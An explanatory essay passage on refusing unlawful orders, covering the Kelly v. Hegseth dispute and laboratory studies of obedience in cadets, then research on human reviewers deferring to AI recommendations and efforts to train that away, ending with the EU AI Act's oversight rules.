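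The Trump administration had sent National Guard troops into several American cities that year, and since September had been attacking boats it accused of smuggling drugs. One of the lawmakers, Senator Elissa Slotkin, told *The New York Times* that serving troops had expressed concern about their own liability for such operations. In *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited news reports that a second strike on one boat had killed survivors clinging to the wreckage. The Defense Department's manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as its example of a clearly illegal order.

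Forty-one former military leaders and a veterans' group defended the video in court as a "restatement of a settled principle of military law", according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth*. Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon's Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* similarly argues that Kelly, the senator and retired Navy captain who became the Pentagon's main target, had not encouraged anyone to reject legal orders because he had spoken only of illegal ones.

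Some critics said the video was too vague to help. The lawmakers named no order they considered illegal, and a writer for Military.com complained that they gave no examples or legal context for a decision that troops make at great personal risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and accused Kelly of undermining the chain of command and advising troops to disobey lawful orders. On appeal, the administration argued that Kelly's later criticism of military operations supported this reading of the video, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*.

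The lawmakers described the duty to refuse correctly, but the complaint about vagueness is partly fair. The video did not explain how a soldier who was unsure about a deployment to Chicago should judge it, or that troops may presume an order is lawful. Hegseth's charge is harder to defend. In an interview on 30 November, Kelly said that a second strike to kill survivors seemed to be a war crime and that he would have refused to carry it out. If such an order was given as the reports suggested, he was talking about refusing an unlawful order.

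The Pentagon opened a review of Kelly's conduct within a week of the video. On 5 January 2026 Hegseth censured him and began proceedings that could lower his retired rank and pension. Federal prosecutors considered charging the six lawmakers under a law against encouraging insubordination in the armed forces, but a grand jury declined to indict any of them, as Straight Arrow News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from punishing Mark Kelly over video* reports.

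Kelly sued, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the Pentagon from punishing him. The government had relied on the principle that serving members of the armed forces have weaker free-speech rights because armies depend on obedience. Leon wrote that no court had ever applied that principle to retired members, and he declined to do so. The administration filed notice of appeal later that month, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026). At a hearing in May, the appeals judges appeared to lean towards Kelly.

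Leon's ruling concerns what a retired officer may say in public, so it offers little protection to serving troops who refuse an order.

If the June survey is right that 80% of troops already recognised the duty to refuse unlawful orders, the video told most of them nothing new. It may have worked as a reminder, like the survey questions that made people less willing to bomb a city. But troops also saw the defense secretary try to cut a senator's pension after the senator stated the rule in public, and some may have concluded that they would be punished far more severely for acting on it. Carpenter's group asked its questions five months before the video appeared. Asking them again could show whether troops had become more or less willing to refuse, although too much else has happened since to attribute any change to the video alone.

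## Belgian officer cadets: obedience measured in the laboratory

Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University in Belgium, has measured how cadets and soldiers respond in a laboratory when an experimenter orders them to hurt someone. Her experiments add to the evidence from surveys, which record what soldiers expect to do, and from well-documented refusals like those at My Lai, which are rare. One of her studies suggested that officer training might make people feel more responsible for their actions, but a later one found that cadets refused harmful orders less often than civilians did.

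### Real shocks for five cents each

In the usual version of the experiment, two volunteers sit facing each other across a table. One of them, the agent, has a keyboard with one key that gives the other person an electric shock and another that doesn't. Beforehand, the researchers increase the current in small steps for each volunteer until it is painful but bearable, so both know how the shocks feel. The agent can also see the other person's hand twitch. Halfway through, they swap roles.

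Each agent makes 120 decisions. In 60 of them, the agent chooses freely and earns five cents per shock. In the other 60, the experimenter stands beside the agent and says which key to press, ordering a shock half the time. The pay per shock is the same.

Using real shocks removes the main doubt about Milgram's experiments, which is whether participants believed the shocks were real. But it is a weaker test of refusal because the shocks are mild, the other person has agreed to them, and the procedure includes nothing like the Milgram learner's demand to be let out. In the first experiment, agents who were free to choose gave a shock about 31 times out of 60, so participants were often ordered to do what they were willing to do anyway.

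In *Why nobody feels responsible for a war crime*, CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reports Caspar as saying that only 16 of the 800 people she had tested around the world refused. That is 2%, compared with 35% in Milgram's 1963 version. With so few refusals to study, Caspar measured how people experienced obeying.

### Judging a gap of half a second

The *sense of agency* is the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. Asking people about it directly is unreliable, because someone who has just hurt another person has a reason to play down their part. Caspar therefore used an indirect measure based on perceived time. People judge the gap between a key press and the sound it produces as shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when the movement is involuntary, for example when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger move. Psychologists call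 this effect *intentional binding*.

In Caspar's experiments, every key press produces a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, whether or not the agent gives a shock. The agent estimates the delay, and a longer estimate counts as a weaker sense of agency.

Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, found that orders lengthened the estimates. In the first experiment, in which some agents took money from the other person instead of giving shocks, the estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when agents chose freely and 437 under orders. In a second experiment, the averages were 366 and 425. Under orders, the estimates were about as long as when the movement was passive. Electrodes on the scalp also recorded a smaller brain response to the tone under orders, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the brain processed the results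 of the action less. When asked directly, people rated their responsibility at 87% for free choices and 35% for ordered actions.

The estimates were longer under orders even when the order was not to harm anyone. Being told what to do seems to weaken the sense of agency in general, not only when the order is to cause harm.

*Obedience and voluntary control* (Brigaglia, 2026) credits these experiments with giving "new vigour" to Milgram's ideas about how obedience works. They support Milgram's claim that people under orders feel less agency over their actions, but they don't show that this feeling makes people obey, since nearly everyone obeyed.

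### Doubts about the measure

Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, criticise the design of the 2016 experiments because the volunteers could retaliate when they swapped roles, free choices always came first, and the experimenter's presence could have influenced the answers. They repeated the money-taking version online without these features. Their 42 participants estimated the interval at 348 milliseconds when free to choose and 370 when forced. The effect is therefore probably real, but the difference was only a third as large as in Caspar's first experiment. Testing people at home may have added noise, and the researchers did not check whether participants believed they were taking money from a real person.

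It is unclear whether the time estimates measure anything like responsibility. In *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had 27 Chinese students choose freely or follow orders about giving a stranger painful shocks, with either a pleasant or an unpleasant sound after each key press. The shocks were fake, but the researchers excluded anyone who had doubted them. The students said they felt more in control when they were free, whichever sound they heard. But under orders, they judged the gap between key press and sound as shorter when the sound was pleasant, even though a pleasant sound does not make anyone more responsible for a shock.

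Niu and colleagues describe two explanations for the sense of agency. It may arise from making a choice, before the result occurs, or people may infer it afterwards from how well the result fits the action. If the second explanation is right, a shorter estimate may partly reflect a belief about cause and effect.

The measure also seems poorly suited to the person giving the orders. In *Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), three volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim. Commanders rated their responsibility at 82% on average, and agents under orders rated theirs at 41%. Yet commanders' time estimates were the same when they gave the order as when they watched an agent choose. *Only giving orders* concludes that neither the commander nor the agent felt agency for the shock. A simpler possibility is that the measure depends on moving one's own finger and can't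 detect the responsibility that comes from telling someone else to act.

Researchers also disagree about what the brain response means. Niu and colleagues cite experiments in which people's brains responded less to sounds they had made themselves, which would make a smaller response a sign of more agency. Caspar's group replies that this happens only when the sound follows the movement almost immediately.

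### Cadets, privates and civilians

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) used the same method to compare soldiers with civilians. All the participants were men. The first study tested first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and civilian students. The second tested another group of first-year cadets, privates, and senior cadets who had trained for about five years and reached the rank of lieutenant.

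| Group | Number | Judged the gap shorter when free than under orders | Brain response to the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | 39 | Yes | Smaller under orders |
| Junior cadets, first study | 38 | No | Smaller under orders |
| Junior cadets, second study | 28 | No | Smaller under orders |
| Privates | 27 | No | Low in both conditions |
| Senior cadets | 30 | Yes | High in both conditions |

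Junior cadets and privates showed no more agency when they could choose than when they were under orders. The researchers suggest that people who regularly take orders come to experience their own decisions as if someone else had made them. Senior cadets, like civilians, showed more agency when they could choose. The researchers attribute this to officer training, which teaches people to take responsibility for their own actions and those of the troops they command, whereas privates' training emphasizes this less.

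Dropout does not seem to explain the senior cadets' stronger sense of agency. If training had changed nobody, and cadets with a weak sense of agency had left before becoming seniors, the juniors who stayed should have had a stronger sense of agency than those who later left. The researchers compared the two groups and found that those who stayed had a weaker one.

This is good evidence against one kind of selection, but the study can't show that training caused the difference. It was *cross-sectional*, meaning it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through their careers. The senior cadets may have differed from the junior ones when they enrolled. They also had a master's degree, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate. In the most relevant comparison, between senior and junior cadets when both were free to choose, the difference was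 not statistically significant.

Another problem is that the researchers tested the cadets in the first study at the very beginning of their training, so that the pairs would not know each other well. If the cadets had barely started taking military orders, years of obedience can't explain their results. They may have adapted very quickly, or people who join an army may differ from other students. The researchers looked for personality traits that would explain the result but found no convincing evidence of any.

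The scoring method adds some uncertainty. The researchers compared each estimate with that person's own average, because people use the scale differently. These scores are good for showing whether someone responds differently when free and when under orders. They make it harder to tell whether a group with no such difference feels little agency in both conditions or a lot in both.

The two measures gave different results when people acted under orders, the condition that matters most for refusing an unlawful order. In that condition, senior cadets' time estimates were no shorter than anyone else's, but their brain response to the tone was larger than that of privates and junior cadets. Officer training may therefore keep people attentive to the results of what they do on command, or it may only affect how they experience their own decisions. Hardly anyone refused, so the researchers could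 not test whether agency helps people refuse.

The cadets who kept the strongest sense of agency were the most likely to leave, which should worry armies if agency does help people refuse harmful orders. Salvatore Lo Bue, an officer who teaches at the academy and helped run the study, told Medical Xpress (2020) that the research could help train soldiers to switch quickly between obeying when required and deciding for themselves. Patrick Haggard, another of the researchers, says in CRCN's *Military members can learn to strengthen their sense of agency* that this possibility depends on studies that follow people over time.

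A later brain-imaging study by Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) compared civilians with military officers trained to take responsibility. Participants again had a weaker sense of agency when following orders than when choosing freely, and the two groups looked similar, according to BIAL Foundation's *A neuroscience approach to investigating how hierarchy influences moral behaviour*. The study included no privates, so it could not test whether low rank weakens the sense of agency.

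### When the experimenter says people can refuse

*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) compared 53 third- and fourth-year officer cadets, who did the task in a brain scanner, with 56 civilians who had done the same task for an earlier study. In trial runs nobody had refused, because people thought that refusing would spoil the experiment. To make refusal common enough to study, Caspar's group told everyone, "you are not obliged to follow my instructions".

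Each participant lay in the scanner and watched live video of the victim's hand. The victim was an actor. The hand visibly twitched, but the researchers had secretly lowered the current until it no longer hurt. The participant heard 80 recorded orders to give a shock and 40 not to. Each participant did this twice, once judging time gaps and once rating the victim's pain.

Every cadet refused to give a shock at least once. In the first task, 62% of cadets refused in at least a tenth of the trials, compared with 75% of civilians. In the second, 66% of cadets and 71% of civilians did. These gaps could easily be due to chance, but cadets also refused less often on average, and that difference just reached statistical significance. Six cadets refused more than 90% of the orders to give a shock.

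Five civilians, but no cadets, gave many shocks after the experimenter had told them not to. Unlike most of the training studies in hospitals and police forces, this experiment measured disobedience to proper orders as well as harmful ones, and cadets obeyed both more than civilians did. However, the proper orders were all to spare the victim, which someone who dislikes hurting people would do anyway. The experiment therefore can't show whether those who most often refused harmful orders would also resist an ordinary instruction, such as to stand guard.

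Money may explain part of the difference between the groups. Civilians kept their five cents per shock, but cadets are not allowed to earn extra money during working hours, so theirs went to a charity. Cadets could therefore see a shock as doing some good, which may have discouraged refusal. The five civilians who gave shocks against orders also earned money by doing so, while cadets would have gained nothing for themselves. The groups also differed in that more of the civilians were women, and the researchers had recruited the civilians through social media.

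The sentence giving people permission to refuse may have made the largest difference. Nobody refused in the trial runs, but every cadet refused at least once after hearing it. The researchers did not assign the sentence at random, and some participants may have taken it as a hint that they *should* refuse. Still, a commander who wants to hear objections can easily say something similar, much as an airline captain tells a new first officer to speak up, but a commander who intends to commit a crime is unlikely to do so.

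### Feeling responsible and refusing

The 2020 study suggested that officer training strengthens the sense of agency, while the 2025 study found that officer cadets refuse orders less often than civilians. These results conflict only if a stronger sense of agency reliably leads people to refuse. It may not, because an officer can feel fully responsible for an action and still think it right to obey. Officer training teaches people both to take responsibility for their decisions and to carry out orders.

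The orders were also probably lawful. An ethics committee had approved the experiment, and the victim had apparently agreed to the shocks. A cadet who trusted the experimenter was presuming, as armies generally teach, that an order is legitimate unless it is plainly wrong. Cadets who refused fewer of these orders would not necessarily refuse fewer orders to shoot prisoners.

Among the cadets, feeling responsible was only weakly associated with refusing, accounting for about 9% of the variation in how often they refused. Feeling sorry for the victim accounted for between 29% and 42%. Cadets who refused more also gave more weight to moral reasons and to their family upbringing, and reported more guilt. However, they answered these questions afterwards, and someone who has refused 70 orders is likely to describe the choice as a moral one.

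The time estimates gave confusing results. Cadets who refused more often had a stronger sense of agency overall, yet cadets showed less agency when they refused than when they obeyed. Tricoche and colleagues suggest that refusing is so unfamiliar to cadets that they don't fully feel that the act is their own. The statistical support for this is weak, and a more cautious analysis of the same data slightly favoured no difference between cadets and civilians.

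Le and Caspar (2026), in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, found the opposite pattern in some people. Participants who identified little with the experimenter showed a greater sense of agency when they refused a harmful order than when they obeyed one, while those who identified strongly showed no such difference. Both groups refused about equally often. This is further evidence against the theory that people obey because they side with the person in charge, although the researchers did not assign anyone to identify with the experimenter. It also means that evidence that a course raised people's sense of agency would not be enough to show that it made them refuse more often.

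The brain scans are less directly useful for training. Civilians and cadets relied on much the same areas. Cadets who refused more often had more activity in the right temporoparietal junction, an area involved in understanding other people's minds, and in the anterior insula, which is involved in emotion. In civilians, refusal was more closely linked to the left temporoparietal junction and part of the prefrontal cortex. Tricoche and colleagues suggest that cadets who refuse share the victim's distress while civilians reason about it, but they warn that each of these areas has many functions.

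### Rwanda, 30 years after the genocide

Caspar has also studied refusal in Rwanda, where during the 1994 genocide some people killed their neighbours on orders and others risked their lives to save them. In a 2022 study, Caspar and two colleagues tested people born after the genocide, 72 in Rwanda and 72 in Belgium. Participants whose brains responded more to another person's pain, and who felt more responsible when they obeyed, refused harmful orders more often.

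Ghent University's *The brains of genocide perpetrators and rescuers analysed* (2026) describes a 2026 study of people who lived through the Rwandan genocide. Caspar's team used portable equipment in rural areas to record the brain activity of former perpetrators, bystanders and rescuers while an experimenter told them to take money from someone or leave it. Rescuers responded more strongly to the other person's sadness, and people with stronger responses refused more often. Former perpetrators were more likely to obey and felt less responsible. The team found no stable difference in brain activity between perpetrators and bystanders.

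The researchers measured the rescuers' empathy three decades after the rescues, so empathy may not be what made them brave. Saving people, and being honoured or remembered for it, could also have made them more sensitive to suffering. More rescuers than others said they had known someone in childhood who had rescued people. This fits the idea that people learn to refuse from examples, though rescuers may also be more likely to remember such stories.

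More than half of the participants across the three groups disobeyed harmful orders, compared with almost nobody in earlier studies of younger Rwandans. Caspar concludes that living through a genocide may change how people weigh authority against morality, but that knowing about it is not enough. Her point about knowledge matches Shelton's finding that people who had just read about Milgram's experiment obeyed anyway. But the older participants were told to take money rather than give shocks, and Caspar's 2022 study found enough refusals among the younger generation to analyse, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

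None of these experiments trained anyone to refuse. Tricoche and colleagues recommend combining lessons on the law with exercises that show soldiers how obedience becomes a habit and how emotions can help them resist, but they have not tested such a course. Fraats, Roy and colleagues are now testing cause and effect more directly. *Impact of empathy for pain on prosocial disobedience*, presented at a conference in Rome in June 2026, uses brain stimulation on civilians and cadets to investigate whether empathy for pain causes people to refuse.

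If empathy makes cadets more likely to refuse harmful orders, a course that increased it would be worth testing on a randomly chosen half of each year's new cadets. The researchers could test everyone on arrival and again when they become officers, and include some ordinary orders that don't involve hurting anyone. They would also need to track the cadets who leave, in case the course drives out the people most likely to refuse.

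## People who check AI systems: deference to machines and attempts to train it away

The cadets in Caspar's laboratory had to obey or refuse the instructions they heard, while someone who checks an AI system's work usually has to decide whether a recommendation on a screen is right. A reviewer who approves a faulty recommendation may have trusted the machine, or may have doubted the recommendation but approved it anyway because a manager wanted it approved or a quota left no time to check.

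Obedience research applies to reviewers who are pressed to approve a system's decisions. A benefits officer whose manager says to stop overturning the system's refusals has an order from a superior, just as Hofling's nurses did. A quota can have the same effect without an explicit order. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours to check 400 loan decisions, or 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can do 96 and has to approve the other 304 more or less unread. A course on automation bias would not help this reviewer, who needs a lower quota or the authority to refuse the current one.

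Deferring to a machine is a different problem from obeying orders, because the machine only gives advice. A private has to dig the trench even if he thinks the sergeant has chosen a bad spot, but a reviewer has reason to follow advice only if it is likely to be right. If a system has been right more often than the reviewer on similar cases, following it is usually sensible. Deference is a mistake only when people trust the system more than its record justifies. Rejecting its advice also requires no confrontation, since a machine can't take offence or dismiss anyone. Reviewers who trust a machine too much are therefore more like the people in Asch's experiments who decided that the group must be right than like Milgram's participants, many of whom knew they were doing wrong.

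### A robot in the experimenter's place

A machine can also give the orders. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used the shortened, ten-switch Polish version of Milgram's procedure. A professor told 20 participants to shock someone in the next room, and a humanoid robot told another 20. In each group, 18 people (90%) pressed all ten switches. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that the two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

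With 20 people in each group, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The professor was also obeyed by 90% of people, which left little room for a robot to get a higher rate. The experiment does show that people will follow harmful orders from a machine, at least in a university laboratory.

It's less clear whose authority participants were accepting. They had volunteered for a study run by scientists, who had put the robot in charge, so they may have obeyed the robot only because they accepted the scientists' authority. Researchers could test this by having the robot give orders after a scientist has told participants that it is malfunctioning, or without a scientist explaining its role.

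Konrad Maj, who supervised the experiment, suggested programming robots to warn people that they can be wrong. An American team tried almost exactly that.

### Reversing a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to imagine that they were controlling an armed drone, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Each of the 12 rounds went like this:

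1. Eight aerial images flashed past for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians.
2. One of the images came back without its symbol. The participant said whether it had shown enemies or civilians, and how confident they were.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed. It had introduced itself as fallible and said that the decision was the participant's. Its answers were random, which the participant didn't know.
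4. The participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% before hearing from the robot to 53.8% after it disagreed. In an online experiment with 423 people, participants changed their identification 67.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is below chance. The robot's appearance made little difference, as people reversed 65.1% of the time even for a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

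Participants were more likely to change their minds if they thought the robot was intelligent. Those in the second experiment also rated it better at the task than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they trusted the robot's competence. This fits the distinction between advice and orders, since someone who believes a partner is the better judge should usually give way when they disagree. The participants were wrong to believe this of the robot, which was guessing, and nobody told them how well they or the robot were doing.

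People reversed their first answer less often when it had been right and when they had been more confident in it. Their first impressions therefore contained useful information, which many of them disregarded.

Professionals make the same mistake on tasks they know well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but still rated only 45.5% correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

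### A little knowledge of AI

Most training for overseers tries to teach them about AI rather than about the task itself. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion, which could be wrong, from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

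How often people switched to match the AI depended on how much they knew about AI, had heard about it and had used it. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a middling amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

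If background causes the change, a short course could make complete beginners more reliant on AI before a longer one made them less so. The survey can't establish that background is the cause, because people with more of it differ in other ways. Only 25 respondents got both factual questions about AI fully right, so few of them were experts. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because it counts people who accept good corrections as well as those who accept bad ones. Horowitz and Kahn looked at accuracy separately and found that, among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with more background in AI made better use of the advice, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

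### Suspicion and discernment

After a course, reviewers may reject more sound outputs as well as more faulty ones, like soldiers who learn to distrust all orders. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from an AI system and 20 of them are faulty (these numbers are invented).

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs caught | 10 of 20 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Good outputs wrongly rejected | 49 of 980 (5%) | 147 of 980 (15%) |
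| All rejections | 59 | 161 |
| Share of rejections that were right | 17% | 9% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.64 | 1.56 |

The reviewer catches more faults after the course but also rejects three times as many good outputs, and each rejection is half as likely to be right.

The last row gives *sensitivity* (d′), a measure from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It equals z(share of faults caught) − z(share of good outputs rejected), where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Before the course, d′ is 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. Afterwards, it is 0.52 − (−1.04) = 1.56. The reviewer has become no better at telling faulty outputs from good ones, and perhaps slightly worse. If the reviewer had caught 14 faults while still rejecting 5% of good outputs, d′ would have risen to 2.17.

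More suspicion can still be worthwhile. The course led to four more catches and 98 more wrong rejections, or about 25 for each extra fault caught. That is worthwhile if the faults are missed cancers and a rejection means a second look at a scan, but not if each rejection delays somebody's wages.

In experiments, people both reject correct advice from AI and accept wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a question-answering contest in which teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI's help, but were misled by it in only 1.7% of cases where they had started out right. The stronger teams tended to ignore good advice, while the weaker ones accepted bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI's label was wrong, 66% of the tutors' answers were also wrong, compared with 75.5% of the public's,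 but tutors were also more likely to reject the AI's label when it was right.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

The best-known trial of trained AI users took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025).

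Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical references. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctor's diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

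Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the cases in the flawed group had none. If doctors in both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered the flawed group's scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. Using ChatGPT was also optional. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was probably larger still among those who did.

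The trial shows that doctors could still be misled by bad advice after a 20-hour course, but not whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 15 points on the flawed cases, or 50. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes an earlier trial, with 60 doctors, that has the same limitation. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give the course to a random half of the doctors and then give flawed advice to a random half of each group. If the course worked, flawed advice would lower the trained doctors' scores less than the untrained doctors', and the trained doctors would still accept good advice.

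### Lessons for students

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a small randomised trial with students in their last year of secondary school. Some of the students received a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it properly. All of them then solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial, students who had read the text also ignored more of the correct suggestions.

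This result is worse than the invented reviewer's, because the students became more suspicious without catching noticeably more errors. Reading that a system makes mistakes gives people a reason to distrust all of its answers but doesn't help them tell which ones are wrong. Shelton's volunteers likewise understood Milgram's experiment but did not apply that understanding.

Practice may work better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) describe a two-hour workshop they ran for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The pupils discussed common faults in chatbot answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a given prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later they did six science problems with a chatbot. Each came with a suggested prompt, but three of the prompts left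 out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Discernment between good and poor prompts (d′) | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Average mark out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop had nearly the opposite effect to the written lesson. The pupils rejected more poor prompts without rejecting many more good ones, and their judgements of the chatbot's answers tracked the quality of the prompt more closely. However, the difference in d′ was not statistically significant, so the workshop may mostly have made pupils act on doubts they would have had anyway. Clerc and colleagues lean towards this explanation. Of the four steps to a refusal, the pupils improved more clearly at acting than at noticing.

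The workshop's result is only suggestive, because the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker than average, the remaining group would have looked better than it should. Two days is also a short delay, given that almost all the respiratory therapy students in Alberta had stopped using their trained phrases after a few months.

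Trainees can't easily judge whether such a lesson has worked. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then a case to diagnose. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds, but not reliably whether the change was an improvement. All the students had attended the lecture, so the results don't show what effect it had.

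### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An organisation can change the reviewer's task instead of training the reviewer. *Cognitive forcing* means making people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by requiring them to record their own first. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), earlier research found that it reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's reasoning, at least for one-off decisions. But three versions failed in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. It helped least with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

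Committing to an answer first is not enough to prevent people from deferring to a machine. The participants in Holbrook's experiments had all answered before the robot spoke, and most of them reversed their answers when it disagreed. Hayden's students had also recorded their diagnoses first. Neither study had a group that saw the advice before answering, and such a group might have done worse.

Deciding first can also make people stick with their mistakes. When teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* began with a wrong answer and saw that one AI agreed with it, they went on to miss the right answer 64.5% of the time.

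The independent answer may be more useful to the organisation than to the person who gave it. When a reviewer's first judgement differs from the machine's, it is more likely that one of them is wrong. The organisation could pass the case to a second reviewer who has seen neither answer, so that the first reviewer cannot back down. This would have preserved some of the correct first impressions that people abandoned in Holbrook's experiments.

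Extra information about how the AI reached its answer often backfires. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some also saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. The researchers had arranged for the combined advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. People who saw the verdicts agree followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and people who saw them disagree took no notice of the disagreement. The researchers had expected disagreements to make people more cautious.

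Prompts that direct people to a specific weak point look more promising. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. Those prompted to examine the plan's assumptions most accurately judged whether there was an error. They also doubted sound work least often, although that difference was not significant. A prompt to ask "what if" questions did no better than no prompt.

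Whether explanations help may depend on how much effort they take to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them was easier than solving the problem from scratch. For example, if a system summarises a contract and links each claim to the clause it is based on, a reviewer can check a claim in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the summary is sound gives the reviewer more to read without helping them check it.

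Paying people for correct answers helps only a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment in which people could consult a model that was usually wrong about the questions. Payment raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without AI answered 27% correctly.

None of these studies isolates the effect of practising on planted errors, which seems the most natural kind of training for this job. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that security staff inspect. A company could similarly slip known faults into a reviewer's ordinary work and reveal each one straight afterwards. The reviewer would learn what this system's faults look like, which they wouldn't learn from a general lesson on AI, and would have a reason to expect one. The health students who watched a doctor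 reuse a tube from the bin weren't expecting a mistake, and many apparently didn't notice it. Because the company would know which outputs were faulty, it could also calculate how many faults the reviewer caught and how many good outputs they rejected. However, reviewers might learn to spot artificial errors and still miss natural ones.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. Makers have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

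- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Asch's results suggest that keeping the checks separate matters a good deal, because a second checker who knows the first one's answer is under pressure to agree.

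Recent amendments delayed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and by a year, to August 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to a real version of Holbrook's drone task.

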